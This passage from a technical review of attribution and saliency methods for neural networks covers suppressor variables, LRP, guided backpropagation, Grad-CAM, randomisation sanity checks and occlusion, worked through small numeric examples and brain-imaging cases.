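| SHAP | Marginal plots, which show that average as a curve |
| LIME | Shapley values for the share of variance explained, computed from a single model |
| Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature | |
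| Counterfactuals, the smallest changes to an input that alter the decision | |

The result for the gradient follows from the example because the gradient of a linear model is its weights. The methods that give the suppressor no importance all take account of correlations in the training data, but this is not sufficient. SHAP takes account of the same correlations when it fills in missing features with a conditional expectation, and it still gives the suppressor importance.

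In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues measured the size of the problem on synthetic images. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, which varied independently of the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. Correlated noise covered the whole image. Because the right half contained no signal, any importance an attribution method assigned there was a false positive.

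They trained linear classifiers on images with different signal strengths and checked whether each method ranked the informative pixels above the others. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Haufe's pattern and FIRM also had a nearly perfect AUROC, but LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the network, had moderate results. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

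All the relations in these images are linear, which favours methods based on linear covariance. Wilming and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how strongly suppressors affect explanations in practice. The benchmark shows that a method can highlight the wrong pixels even when the classifier is nearly perfect, but its percentages may not apply to brain scans.

### Is it wrong to highlight a suppressor?

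In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution methods should assign importance to a feature only when that feature, by itself, is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and present it as a necessary condition for common uses of attribution maps, not as a complete definition of a correct explanation.

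Researchers can test this condition on data, but it considers features one at a time and so misses information that lies in combinations. Suppose a disease is present exactly when one of two voxels is bright and the other is dark, and each voxel is bright half the time, independently of the other. Neither voxel alone is related to the disease, but together they determine it. The condition would rule out giving importance to either. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for images in which the information lies in the relations between pixels.

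Another reply is that a faithful map should show suppressors, because the model uses them. In the two-voxel example, removing the suppressor raises the variance of the error from 0.19 to 1. A map that omitted the suppressor would not explain why the model is so accurate. Wilming and colleagues accept that maps of a feature's influence can be useful for debugging.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the x1 − x2 example, if the noise rises by 1, both measurements rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same. Across real cases, the prediction is therefore unrelated to x2. Changing x2 affects the prediction only if x1 is left alone, which never happens in the data. The weight of −1 correctly describes the effect of this artificial change, but not how the prediction varies from one patient to another.

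Which features should count as important depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to remove unnecessary inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A researcher looking for brain regions affected by a disease needs to know which voxels vary with the disease, so a suppressor would be a false discovery.

Neither answer is enough by itself for a regulator. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the regulator cannot tell from the weight alone whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to cancel a difference between the sexes in some other input, so that the score no longer depends on sex.

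A clinician likewise needs to know both what the network uses and what varies with the disease. Without the second answer, they may take a suppressor for a sign of disease, or reject a good model because it highlights a region with no known connection to the diagnosis. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, note that researchers can separate the possible cases by combining a model of all the features with statistical tests of each feature alone:

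| | Network uses the voxel | Network does not use the voxel |
|---|---|---|
| **Voxel alone varies with the target** | Informative and used | Informative but not needed by this network |
| **Voxel alone does not vary with the target** | Suppressor, or part of an informative combination | Irrelevant |

For the 62-year-old with a predicted age of 71, the column depends on the network, but the row depends on scans of many other people.

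### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Haufe's transformation applies to linear models. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues proposed two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, that extend the idea to deep networks. Both use the training data to estimate a pattern for every unit, based on how the unit's inputs vary with its output. PatternNet then goes backwards through the network from the score to the image, using these patterns in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of each weight and the corresponding pattern entry.

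For a single linear unit, PatternAttribution amounts to using the noise in the input as the baseline. In Haufe's example, the image (6, 5) consists of a signal of 1 and noise of 5. With weights (1, −1) and a baseline of zero, the contributions are 6 and −5. The pattern is (1, 0), so the signal part of the image is (1, 0) and the noise part is (5, 5). If we use (5, 5) as the baseline, the inputs differ from it by 1 and 0, and the contributions are 1 and 0. Both sets of contributions add up to the score of 1, but the suppressor's contribution is zero only in the second.

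Mauri and colleagues' objection affects the two methods differently. In the hippocampus example, the model that uses only the left voxel has weights (1, 0) and the pattern (1, 1). PatternNet returns (1, 1), so it also highlights the voxel that the model ignores. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights and the pattern element by element and returns (1, 0). At least for a single linear unit, PatternAttribution highlights only inputs that the unit uses and that vary with its output.

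PatternNet and PatternAttribution performed best on individual images in Wilming and colleagues' benchmark. But the benchmark's network had a single layer and was effectively linear, so it did not test whether the methods work in deep networks. The maps for individual images also looked much like the average map and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. If the same happened with brain scans, a patient's map would mostly show how brains change with age in general, and little about why this patient's prediction was 71.

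Haufe and colleagues mention two more recent extensions to non-linear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal. They report improved results on non-linear benchmarks and state that both methods have the statistical association property under certain conditions.

### Visual salience

Importance may also depend on how conspicuous a feature is in the image, whether or not the network has learned anything from it. Clark and colleagues tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained small convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling on three versions of the data:

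- Confounded: the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class.
- Balanced: it appeared on half of the images in each class, so it gave no information about the class.
- No watermark: the network never saw it during training.

The networks trained on confounded data learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC (the probability that a random dog picture receives a higher dog score than a random cat picture) was 0.92 on similarly confounded data but fell to 0.79 on balanced data. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both.

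Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods. For each attribution map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, even for networks trained without it.

The table below shows how much of the variation in this ratio two factors could explain. The first is whether the test image had a watermark, measured across all three kinds of training, and the second is whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data. The last two rows are comparisons that do not involve a network.

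| Method | Watermark in the test image | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε rule | 67% | 3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ rule | 54% | 3% |
| Edge-detection filter | 39% | 0% |
| The image itself | 51% | 0% |

The maps therefore gave nearly the same importance to a watermark whether or not it predicted the class. Importance was slightly higher after confounded training, as expected, but the highest ratios came from the networks trained without watermarks.

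To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the watermarked area more importance. The reversal is unsurprising for methods that multiply by a pixel's difference from a baseline of zero, because the bright watermark now has values close to zero.

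A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. Networks trained on data in which lightness helped predict the class had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 on balanced ones. Again, the importance that attribution methods gave to lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was, and much less on what the network had learned. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness more importance in altered images only if the network had learned to use lightness as a clue.

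Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the image dominate the maps, largely regardless of the model. Their results clearly show that a map can highlight a feature the network has not learned to associate with the target. The results are weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the network's calculation, because an unfamiliar watermark can still affect the score. It apparently did here, since the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. Some of the importance the maps gave to the watermark may therefore have been correct.

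The analysis also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark pushed the score towards "dog" or "cat". A network that had learned the shortcut might differ from the others in the direction of the effect more than in its size. Clark and colleagues tested only one general type of network and used default settings for the attribution methods.

They did not test brain scans, but they point out that lesions often stand out from surrounding tissue in MRI. A map that highlights a lesion may do so partly because the lesion is conspicuous. The same could be true of the ventricles, which have a strong edge in a T1-weighted scan where their dark fluid meets brighter tissue. Applying an edge-detection filter to the patient's scan would show how much of the attribution map the filter can reproduce without the network.

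## Methods that pass the score backwards through the layers

The attribution methods in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment all work backwards from the score to the voxels. At each layer, they start with a number for every output and use a rule to turn these into numbers for the inputs. We call these numbers the backward signal. The methods differ mainly in their rules for convolution, ReLU and pooling, which affect how much the map reflects the network rather than just the image.

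These methods all reuse information that the computer stored while the network processed the scan, such as which units were active and which value was the largest in each pool. They do not invert the network, because they require this stored information and could not work from the predicted age of 71 alone.

### The gradient and two variants

To compute the gradient, the computer starts with a signal of 1 at the score and applies these rules:

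- Linear layer: multiply the signal by the weight of each input.
- Max pooling: send the whole signal to the position of the largest value and zero to the others.
- ReLU: keep the signal if the value before ReLU was positive, and otherwise replace it with zero.
- Convolution: for each input voxel, take every output that used the voxel, multiply its signal by the filter weight that connected the two, and add up the products.

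For a stride of 1, with s as the signal at the outputs, the convolution rule is

g(p) = Σ w(q) · s(p − q)

This is a convolution with the flipped filter.

In the four-voxel network with the image (3, 1, 2, 1), the final weight turns the 1 into a 2. Pooling sends the 2 to h1, because h1 = 2 is larger than h2 = 1. The ReLU passes it through unchanged, and the filter weights 1 and −1 give the gradient (2, −2, 0, 0). Simonyan and colleagues plotted absolute values, which here are (2, 2, 0, 0). Their map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, but not whether increasing a pixel raises or lowers the score.

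A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each voxel's gradient by its intensity. The products here are (6, −2, 0, 0). They sum to 4, and adding the final bias of −1 gives the score of 3. In any network of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers, the score equals the sum of these products plus a constant that comes from the biases. The method does not assign this constant to any voxel, even when it is large.

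SmoothGrad, the average over noisy copies of the image that Levakov and colleagues used for their brain-age networks, has the formula

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σ E(x + gᵢ)

Here E is the method that produces each map, usually the gradient, and the N noise images gᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the four-voxel network with σ = 0.5, the pooling step selects the second pair in about 16% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient over many copies is about (1.68, −1.68, 0.32, −0.32). Unlike the plain gradient, this average shows that x3 and x4 can affect the score. But it is the gradient of a blurred version of the score, and the researcher sets the amount of blur by choosing σ.

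### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation inside a network. Their method, DeconvNet, sets all other activations in that layer to zero. It then undoes the pooling, passes the backward signal through a ReLU and applies the flipped filters, repeating these steps until it reaches the image.

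DeconvNet needs the positions of the maxima to undo max pooling, but the pooled values do not contain them. Zeiler and Fergus store these positions, which they call switches, while the network processes the image. In the four-voxel network, the switch records that the pooled value of 2 came from h1. Some of the spatial detail in DeconvNet's pictures therefore comes from the switches rather than the score.

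The pictures can still help find faults in a network. Zeiler and Fergus saw artefacts in the second layer of AlexNet and traced them to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced the stride to 2 and the filter width from 11 to 7 pixels, and the network classified images more accurately.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet treats convolution and max pooling exactly as the gradient does, and differs only at the ReLU. The gradient depends on whether the unit was active, while DeconvNet depends on whether the backward signal is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires both. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a combination of the two masks. The table shows what each method passes on:

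| Value before ReLU | Backward signal | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the four-voxel network all three methods give (2, −2, 0, 0), because no negative signal reaches a ReLU. In a brain-age network, some features in the last hidden layer lower the predicted age and so receive a negative signal. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation remove these signals, so a map for the 62-year-old may leave out whatever made the brain look younger.

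Springenberg and colleagues designed guided backpropagation for networks without max pooling, where DeconvNet has no switches and often works poorly. Guided backpropagation worked well on these networks because it used a record of which ReLUs were active in place of the switches. Like the switches, this record is information stored from the image.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score instead of its rate of change. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines a unit's relevance as the amount of the score it receives. The relevance in every layer must add up to the score, a property known as conservation.

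A ReLU passes relevance on unchanged, and max pooling normally passes all of it to the largest value. At a convolution or linear layer, unit j divides its relevance R(j) among its inputs. In the basic rule, input i receives

R(i←j) = [z(i,j) / z(j)] · R(j)

Here z(i,j) is the input multiplied by its weight, and z(j) is the sum of these terms plus the bias. Each input's score is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds into.

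In the four-voxel network, the final layer computes the score as 2 · 2 − 1 = 3. The pooled value contributes 4 and the bias contributes −1, so the basic rule assigns the pooled value 4/3 of the score, which is 4. Biases can add or absorb relevance in this way, so relevance is only approximately conserved unless their share is also counted.

Pooling passes the 4 units to h1, whose inputs contribute the terms 3 and −1, with a sum of 2. The basic rule gives x1 3/2 of the 4 units and x2 −1/2 of them. Two other rules treat positive and negative terms separately:

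R(i←j) = [α · z⁺(i,j)/z⁺(j) − β · z⁻(i,j)/z⁻(j)] · R(j), with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative terms and their sums. (Bach and colleagues write the formula with a plus and require α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) With α = 1 and β = 0, only inputs with positive terms receive relevance. Applied to the 4 units at h1, the rules give:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total |
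|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

All three rules conserve the total, so we cannot use conservation to choose between them. Even α = 5 and β = 4, which gives (20, −16, 0, 0), conserves it. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this and define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. They also describe a bad rule that conserves relevance but divides it according to the absolute size of each term. Here that rule would give (3, 1, 0, 0), which assigns x2 a positive share even though x2 lowers the score.

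The basic rule gives the same result as gradient × input in networks that contain only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020, *When Explanations Lie*). If a unit's relevance equals its value times its gradient, dividing by z(j) cancels the value, and each input receives its value times its gradient.

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. With terms of 3 and −2.99, the shares are 300 and −299 times the unit's relevance. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε, but it loses some relevance. With ε = 0.5, the earlier example becomes (4.8, −1.6, 0, 0), which sums to 3.2.

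There is also a choice of how to divide relevance among a pool's inputs. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) divide it in proportion to the squares of the input values. For h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, and the basic rule then gives (4.8, −1.6, 1.6, −0.8). The second pair of voxels now receives relevance, and the total is still 4.

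### Deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT

In 2017, Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which derives its rules by approximating each unit with a linear function. Wherever a layer's inputs come from a ReLU and so cannot be negative, the result is the positive-only rule. Voxels have a lowest possible intensity l and a highest possible intensity h, for which there is a separate rule. It divides a unit's relevance in proportion to

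x(i) · w(i,j) − l · w⁺(i,j) − h · w⁻(i,j)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. In effect, the rule compares each voxel with the intensity that would have lowered the unit's value most. If intensities in the four-voxel network run from 0 to 4, then x1 is 3 above its worst value and x2 is 3 below its worst value, and the result is (2, 2, 0, 0). If they run from 0 to 10, the result is (1, 3, 0, 0). Here x2 has a positive share because it could have been brighter, and its share depends on how much brighter the rule assumes it could have been.

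DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares the image with a baseline. At each ReLU, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, and uses this ratio in place of the slope that the gradient uses. This solves the saturation problem in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Between a baseline of x = 0 and x = 2, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1, so the ratio is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the function's output.

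If pooling passes the whole change to the largest value, DeepLIFT gives (6, −2, 0, 0) for the four-voxel network with a black baseline and (4, 0, 0, 0) with a grey one. Integrated gradients gives the same results for these baselines, although the two methods differ in general. DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative contributions separately. At a linear layer, a negative weight turns positive contributions into negative ones and negative contributions into positive ones.

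### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, passes the signal back only as far as the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over all positions in each channel, uses these averages to weight the channels, and adds them up:

a(k) = average over all positions of ∂S/∂A(k)

map = ReLU(Σ a(k) · A(k))

Here S is the score and A(k) is channel k. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the scan.

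In the four-voxel network, the only channel contains h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The gradient is 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, so Grad-CAM multiplies the channel by the average, 1, which gives the map (2, 1). Copying each value to the voxels beneath it gives (2, 2, 1, 1). The second pair of voxels receives half as much as the first, even though its gradient is zero, because averaging discards the position of the gradient. Grad-CAM also cannot distinguish x1 from x2, which have opposite effects. Its final ReLU removes places where the weighted sum is negative, so a Grad-CAM map of a brain-age prediction does not show what lowered the prediction.

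The loss of resolution is much greater in a three-dimensional network. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour in scans of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. Its last feature maps measure 4 × 4 × 4, so Grad-CAM produces 64 numbers for about 2.1 million voxels. Each number covers a cube 32 voxels wide, roughly the size of an average tumour. Interpolating between the cubes smooths the map but adds no information about the prediction.

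The map can be even less precise than a cube of this size suggests, because each value in the last layer can depend on a much larger region. The pattern that produced a high value may therefore lie outside the cube that the map highlights.

Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer map, but the features it shows are simpler and less specific to the class. Pagonis and colleagues instead trained a decoder to reconstruct the scan from the last feature maps together with those of earlier layers, then applied Grad-CAM to the decoder's average output. The resulting map has full resolution, but it explains the reconstruction rather than the class score. Its detail came mainly from the earlier layers. Without them, the highest point of the map never fell on the tumour.

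Grad-CAM is coarse, but it and its variants were the most common family of methods in the 32 studies of volumetric medical imaging that Bhati and colleagues reviewed.

### Testing the methods on random networks

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways:

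- They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the last layer and continuing towards the first, and recomputed the maps after each step. They also randomised single layers.
- They trained networks on data with shuffled labels, until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

If retraining the network on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses left a method's maps unchanged, those maps would explain nothing about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

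The tests included a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothes. Randomising the weights substantially changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation or from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. When a network was trained with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

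Sixt and colleagues found that a software bug had kept guided backpropagation's maps unchanged when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's early layers. With the bug fixed, the maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues got different results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depending on how they compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the image, so in a picture of a digit on a black background, the background always receives zero and the digit's shape remains visible whatever the weights are. A clinician who looks only at the outline could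 mistake such a map for an explanation.

Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine outputs around it are active. The pattern of active outputs is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out. This may be one reason attribution maps resemble the output of an edge-detection filter.

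### Why some rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in many other methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, several versions of LRP, and PatternAttribution. They also found a mathematical cause for it in the positive-only rule, which multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix of non-negative shares. Over the whole backward pass, the product of these matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one.

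A small example shows the effect. Suppose that every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to one unit below and 30% to the other, in mirror image. We start once with all the relevance on the first unit, which could stand for "disease", and once with all of it on the second, which could stand for "healthy":

| Layers passed | Starting from "disease" | Starting from "healthy" | Cosine similarity |
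|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.95 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 if they differ only in scale. After five layers, the explanations for opposite diagnoses are almost identical, although the values in each still add up to 1.

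A rank-one matrix C has the form c · γᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by any signal v from the later layers gives c times a single number, γᵀv, so the signal can change the size or sign of the map but not its pattern. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them, which removes the differences in size too.

The theorem requires the sequence of non-negative matrices to approach a limit, and it excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. It applies to an infinite product, but in simulations the product converged exponentially fast. Convolutions slow the convergence because each output depends only on nearby inputs. With filters one voxel wide, the product would converge separately at each position, so the later layers could still make one region brighter than another. Wider filters overlap and gradually connect the positions.

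To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two random signals. They passed both back towards the image and computed the cosine similarity between them at each layer. They did this for 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two photograph classifiers, and with a small six-layer network. All the methods with modified rules reached a median similarity of at least 0.99, except the basic LRP rule, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, LRP with α = 5 and β = 4. With the positive-only rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

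They also kept the network and image fixed but explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The methods that had converged produced almost the same map for both classes. For one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

Negative relevance can prevent this convergence. If each unit in the small example passed on 120% and −20% instead of 70% and 30%, the total would still be conserved, but the difference between the two explanations would grow at every layer. Negative relevance does not always prevent convergence, though. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 still converged in the experiments. Larger values of α and β weakened the convergence but made the maps noisy.

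Among the methods with modified rules that separate positive from negative contributions, only DeepLIFT did not converge. Its positive and negative contributions influence each other, because a negative weight turns a negative contribution into a positive one. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, the calculation for each sign became a separate product of matrices, and DeepLIFT converged too.

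Researchers who use LRP often combine rules, with the basic rule in the final dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutions. Sixt and colleagues found that this made the maps of VGG-16 respond to changes in the last layers, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or darker, while the finer pattern within each area hardly changed. In ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer after global average pooling, the combination did not solve the problem.

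They suggest that this may not matter for every application. One study of Alzheimer's disease used the positive-only rule on brain MRI, where simple local features may be enough to predict the disease. The map could then be a reasonable guide to where those features are. But it would be a poor guide to whether the network counts them for or against the disease, because that depends on the later layers. In a brain-age network, the map could look the same whether the last layer treated large ventricles as a sign of age or of youth.

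### Objections to the tests

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, object to using randomisation tests to rank methods. Their first objection is that the tests reward noise. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, one factor of which is

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

Here A and B are corresponding patches of two maps, and C is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned random numbers would therefore score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which could partly explain the gradients' good results.

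Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the later layers leaves much of the calculation intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure:

- If the early layers do not respond to a voxel, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random.
- Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP map that passed through the skip connection barely changed.
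- Large activations tend to dominate the next layer even if its weights are random. Take two equally large groups of activations, with every value in one at least five times as large as any in the other. According to their theorem, the chance that the small activations outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 6%.

They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradient-based methods in a different test, which replaces the highest-ranked parts of a photograph with a blurred copy and measures how far the prediction falls. They acknowledge that this test also has problems, because the altered images are partly unrealistic and the result depends on how they are altered. They still accept weight randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all.

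These are good reasons not to treat the most changeable map as the best. They are weaker against the cosine measurement by Sixt and colleagues, which does not use SSIM, and against the comparison of the cat and spaniel maps, which did not involve randomising the network. Large activations and unresponsive voxels explain why those two maps should overlap, but not why they should be practically identical. However, Binder and colleagues used LRP with different rules in different layers, so the results for the pure positive-only rule do not necessarily apply to every version of LRP.

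The outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the task. In most photographs a single object determines the label, so a map that highlights the object looks right whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with two objects and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. For each network, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object it was trained to recognise, and their maps differed from those of a random network. On these tasks the test gave no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation. A method can therefore distinguish between two objects in separate places and still fail to show how the last layer uses a feature within one object.

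### Alignment with the image

The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its rule for the ReLU is not a fixed matrix. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that guided backpropagation essentially recovers the image in networks with random weights. DeconvNet does much the same when the network has max pooling.

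*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends this explanation to LRP with the positive-only rule and to deep Taylor decomposition. All these methods remove negative terms from the backward signal, and the paper shows that this makes the map look more like the image.

Take an image of two voxels, (3, 1), and four filters with weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). ReLU leaves only the first and third filters active, with values 3 and 1. Suppose the later layers send them signals of 2 and −2:

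| Signals at the active filters | Map | Cosine similarity to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 2 and −2 | (2, −2) | 0.45 |
| Guided backpropagation: 2 and 0 | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| The filters' own activations: 3 and 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |

An active filter points at least partly in the direction of the image, since otherwise its output would not be positive. Adding active filters with positive weights therefore gives something similar to the image. Zheng and colleagues prove that with enough random filters in one hidden layer, whose directions are spread evenly, the result is approximately the image. They also prove that the similarity increases if the signal passed back to a layer already resembles that layer's activations. Each layer can therefore bring the signal closer to the activations below it, down to the image.

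In VGG-16, the maps became more similar to the image as Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rules to more layers. The effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. In one example, maps from trained networks kept the edges of a bird but lost background detail, such as the branches around it, because this detail did not activate units in the later layers.

To test the rival explanation that large activations are the main cause, Zheng and colleagues passed back signals from only the largest 10% of activations in a layer, or only the smallest 10% above zero. When the signals started from the higher layers, both versions produced nearly the same map, so the size of the activations cannot be the main cause.

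To test the rank-one explanation, they deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them. They read the theorem as implying that no change to these layers should matter, but the maps lost much of their content. This evidence is weaker, because deleting most weights can create the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes. Both mechanisms may operate in the same network. Non-negative matrices would make different signals converge, and alignment would explain why they converge on something that looks like the image.

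Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show the information in the image that the network uses, not a score for each voxel. This is partly plausible for trained networks, since the lost background did not reach the later layers. But random networks, which have learned nothing about the task, produce even more recognisable maps. A sharp picture of a patient's ventricles may therefore mean only that the early layers respond to their edges. To check this for the predicted age of 71, a researcher could randomise the last layers and compute the map again. Any pattern that appears in both maps does not depend on what those layers learned about age.

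## Methods that change the image and compare predictions

A researcher can change part of the scan, run the network again and compare the two predictions. This treats the network as a closed box, rather than passing the score backwards through it. Munroe and colleagues call these methods perturbation-based.

### Occlusion

The simplest of these methods, occlusion, covers one part of the scan at a time:

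1. Run the network on the original scan and record the prediction.
2. Cover a patch, usually a cube, with a fixed value such as zero.
3. Run the network on the altered scan and assign the change in the prediction to the patch's position.
4. Move the patch and repeat until it has covered the whole scan.

If covering a patch lowers the predicted age from 71 to 68, the map shows 3 years at that position. For a diagnosis, the map usually shows how much the probability of that diagnosis falls.

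For the four-voxel network and the image (3, 1, 2, 1), with its score of 3, this table adds larger patches to the single-voxel removals worked out earlier, again with zero as the replacement:

| Covered voxels | Altered image | Score | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | (3, 0, 2, 1) | 5 | −2 |
| x3 | (3, 1, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| x4 | (3, 1, 2, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
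| x3 and x4 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| All four | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | 4 |

The effects of single voxels add up to 0 and those of the two pairs add up to 2, but covering everything lowers the score by 4. For the pairs, the gap comes from redundancy. When a patch covers only the first pair, the second pair keeps the score at 1. Covering only the second pair changes nothing because the first pair still determines the score, so occlusion assigns the second pair an effect of 0, even though covering it after the first pair lowers the score by another 2.

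When different parts of an image provide the same evidence, covering them one at a time can hide every contribution. In the image (3, 1, 3, 1), covering either pair leaves the score at 3, while covering both lowers it to −1. A map made with patches two voxels wide would therefore be zero everywhere. A brain-age network that gets the same evidence from the left and the right hippocampus could behave like this. Covering can also overcount contributions when the score depends on two voxels together. For x1 · x2 at (1, 1), covering either voxel lowers the score by 1, so the effects add up to 2 although the score is 1.

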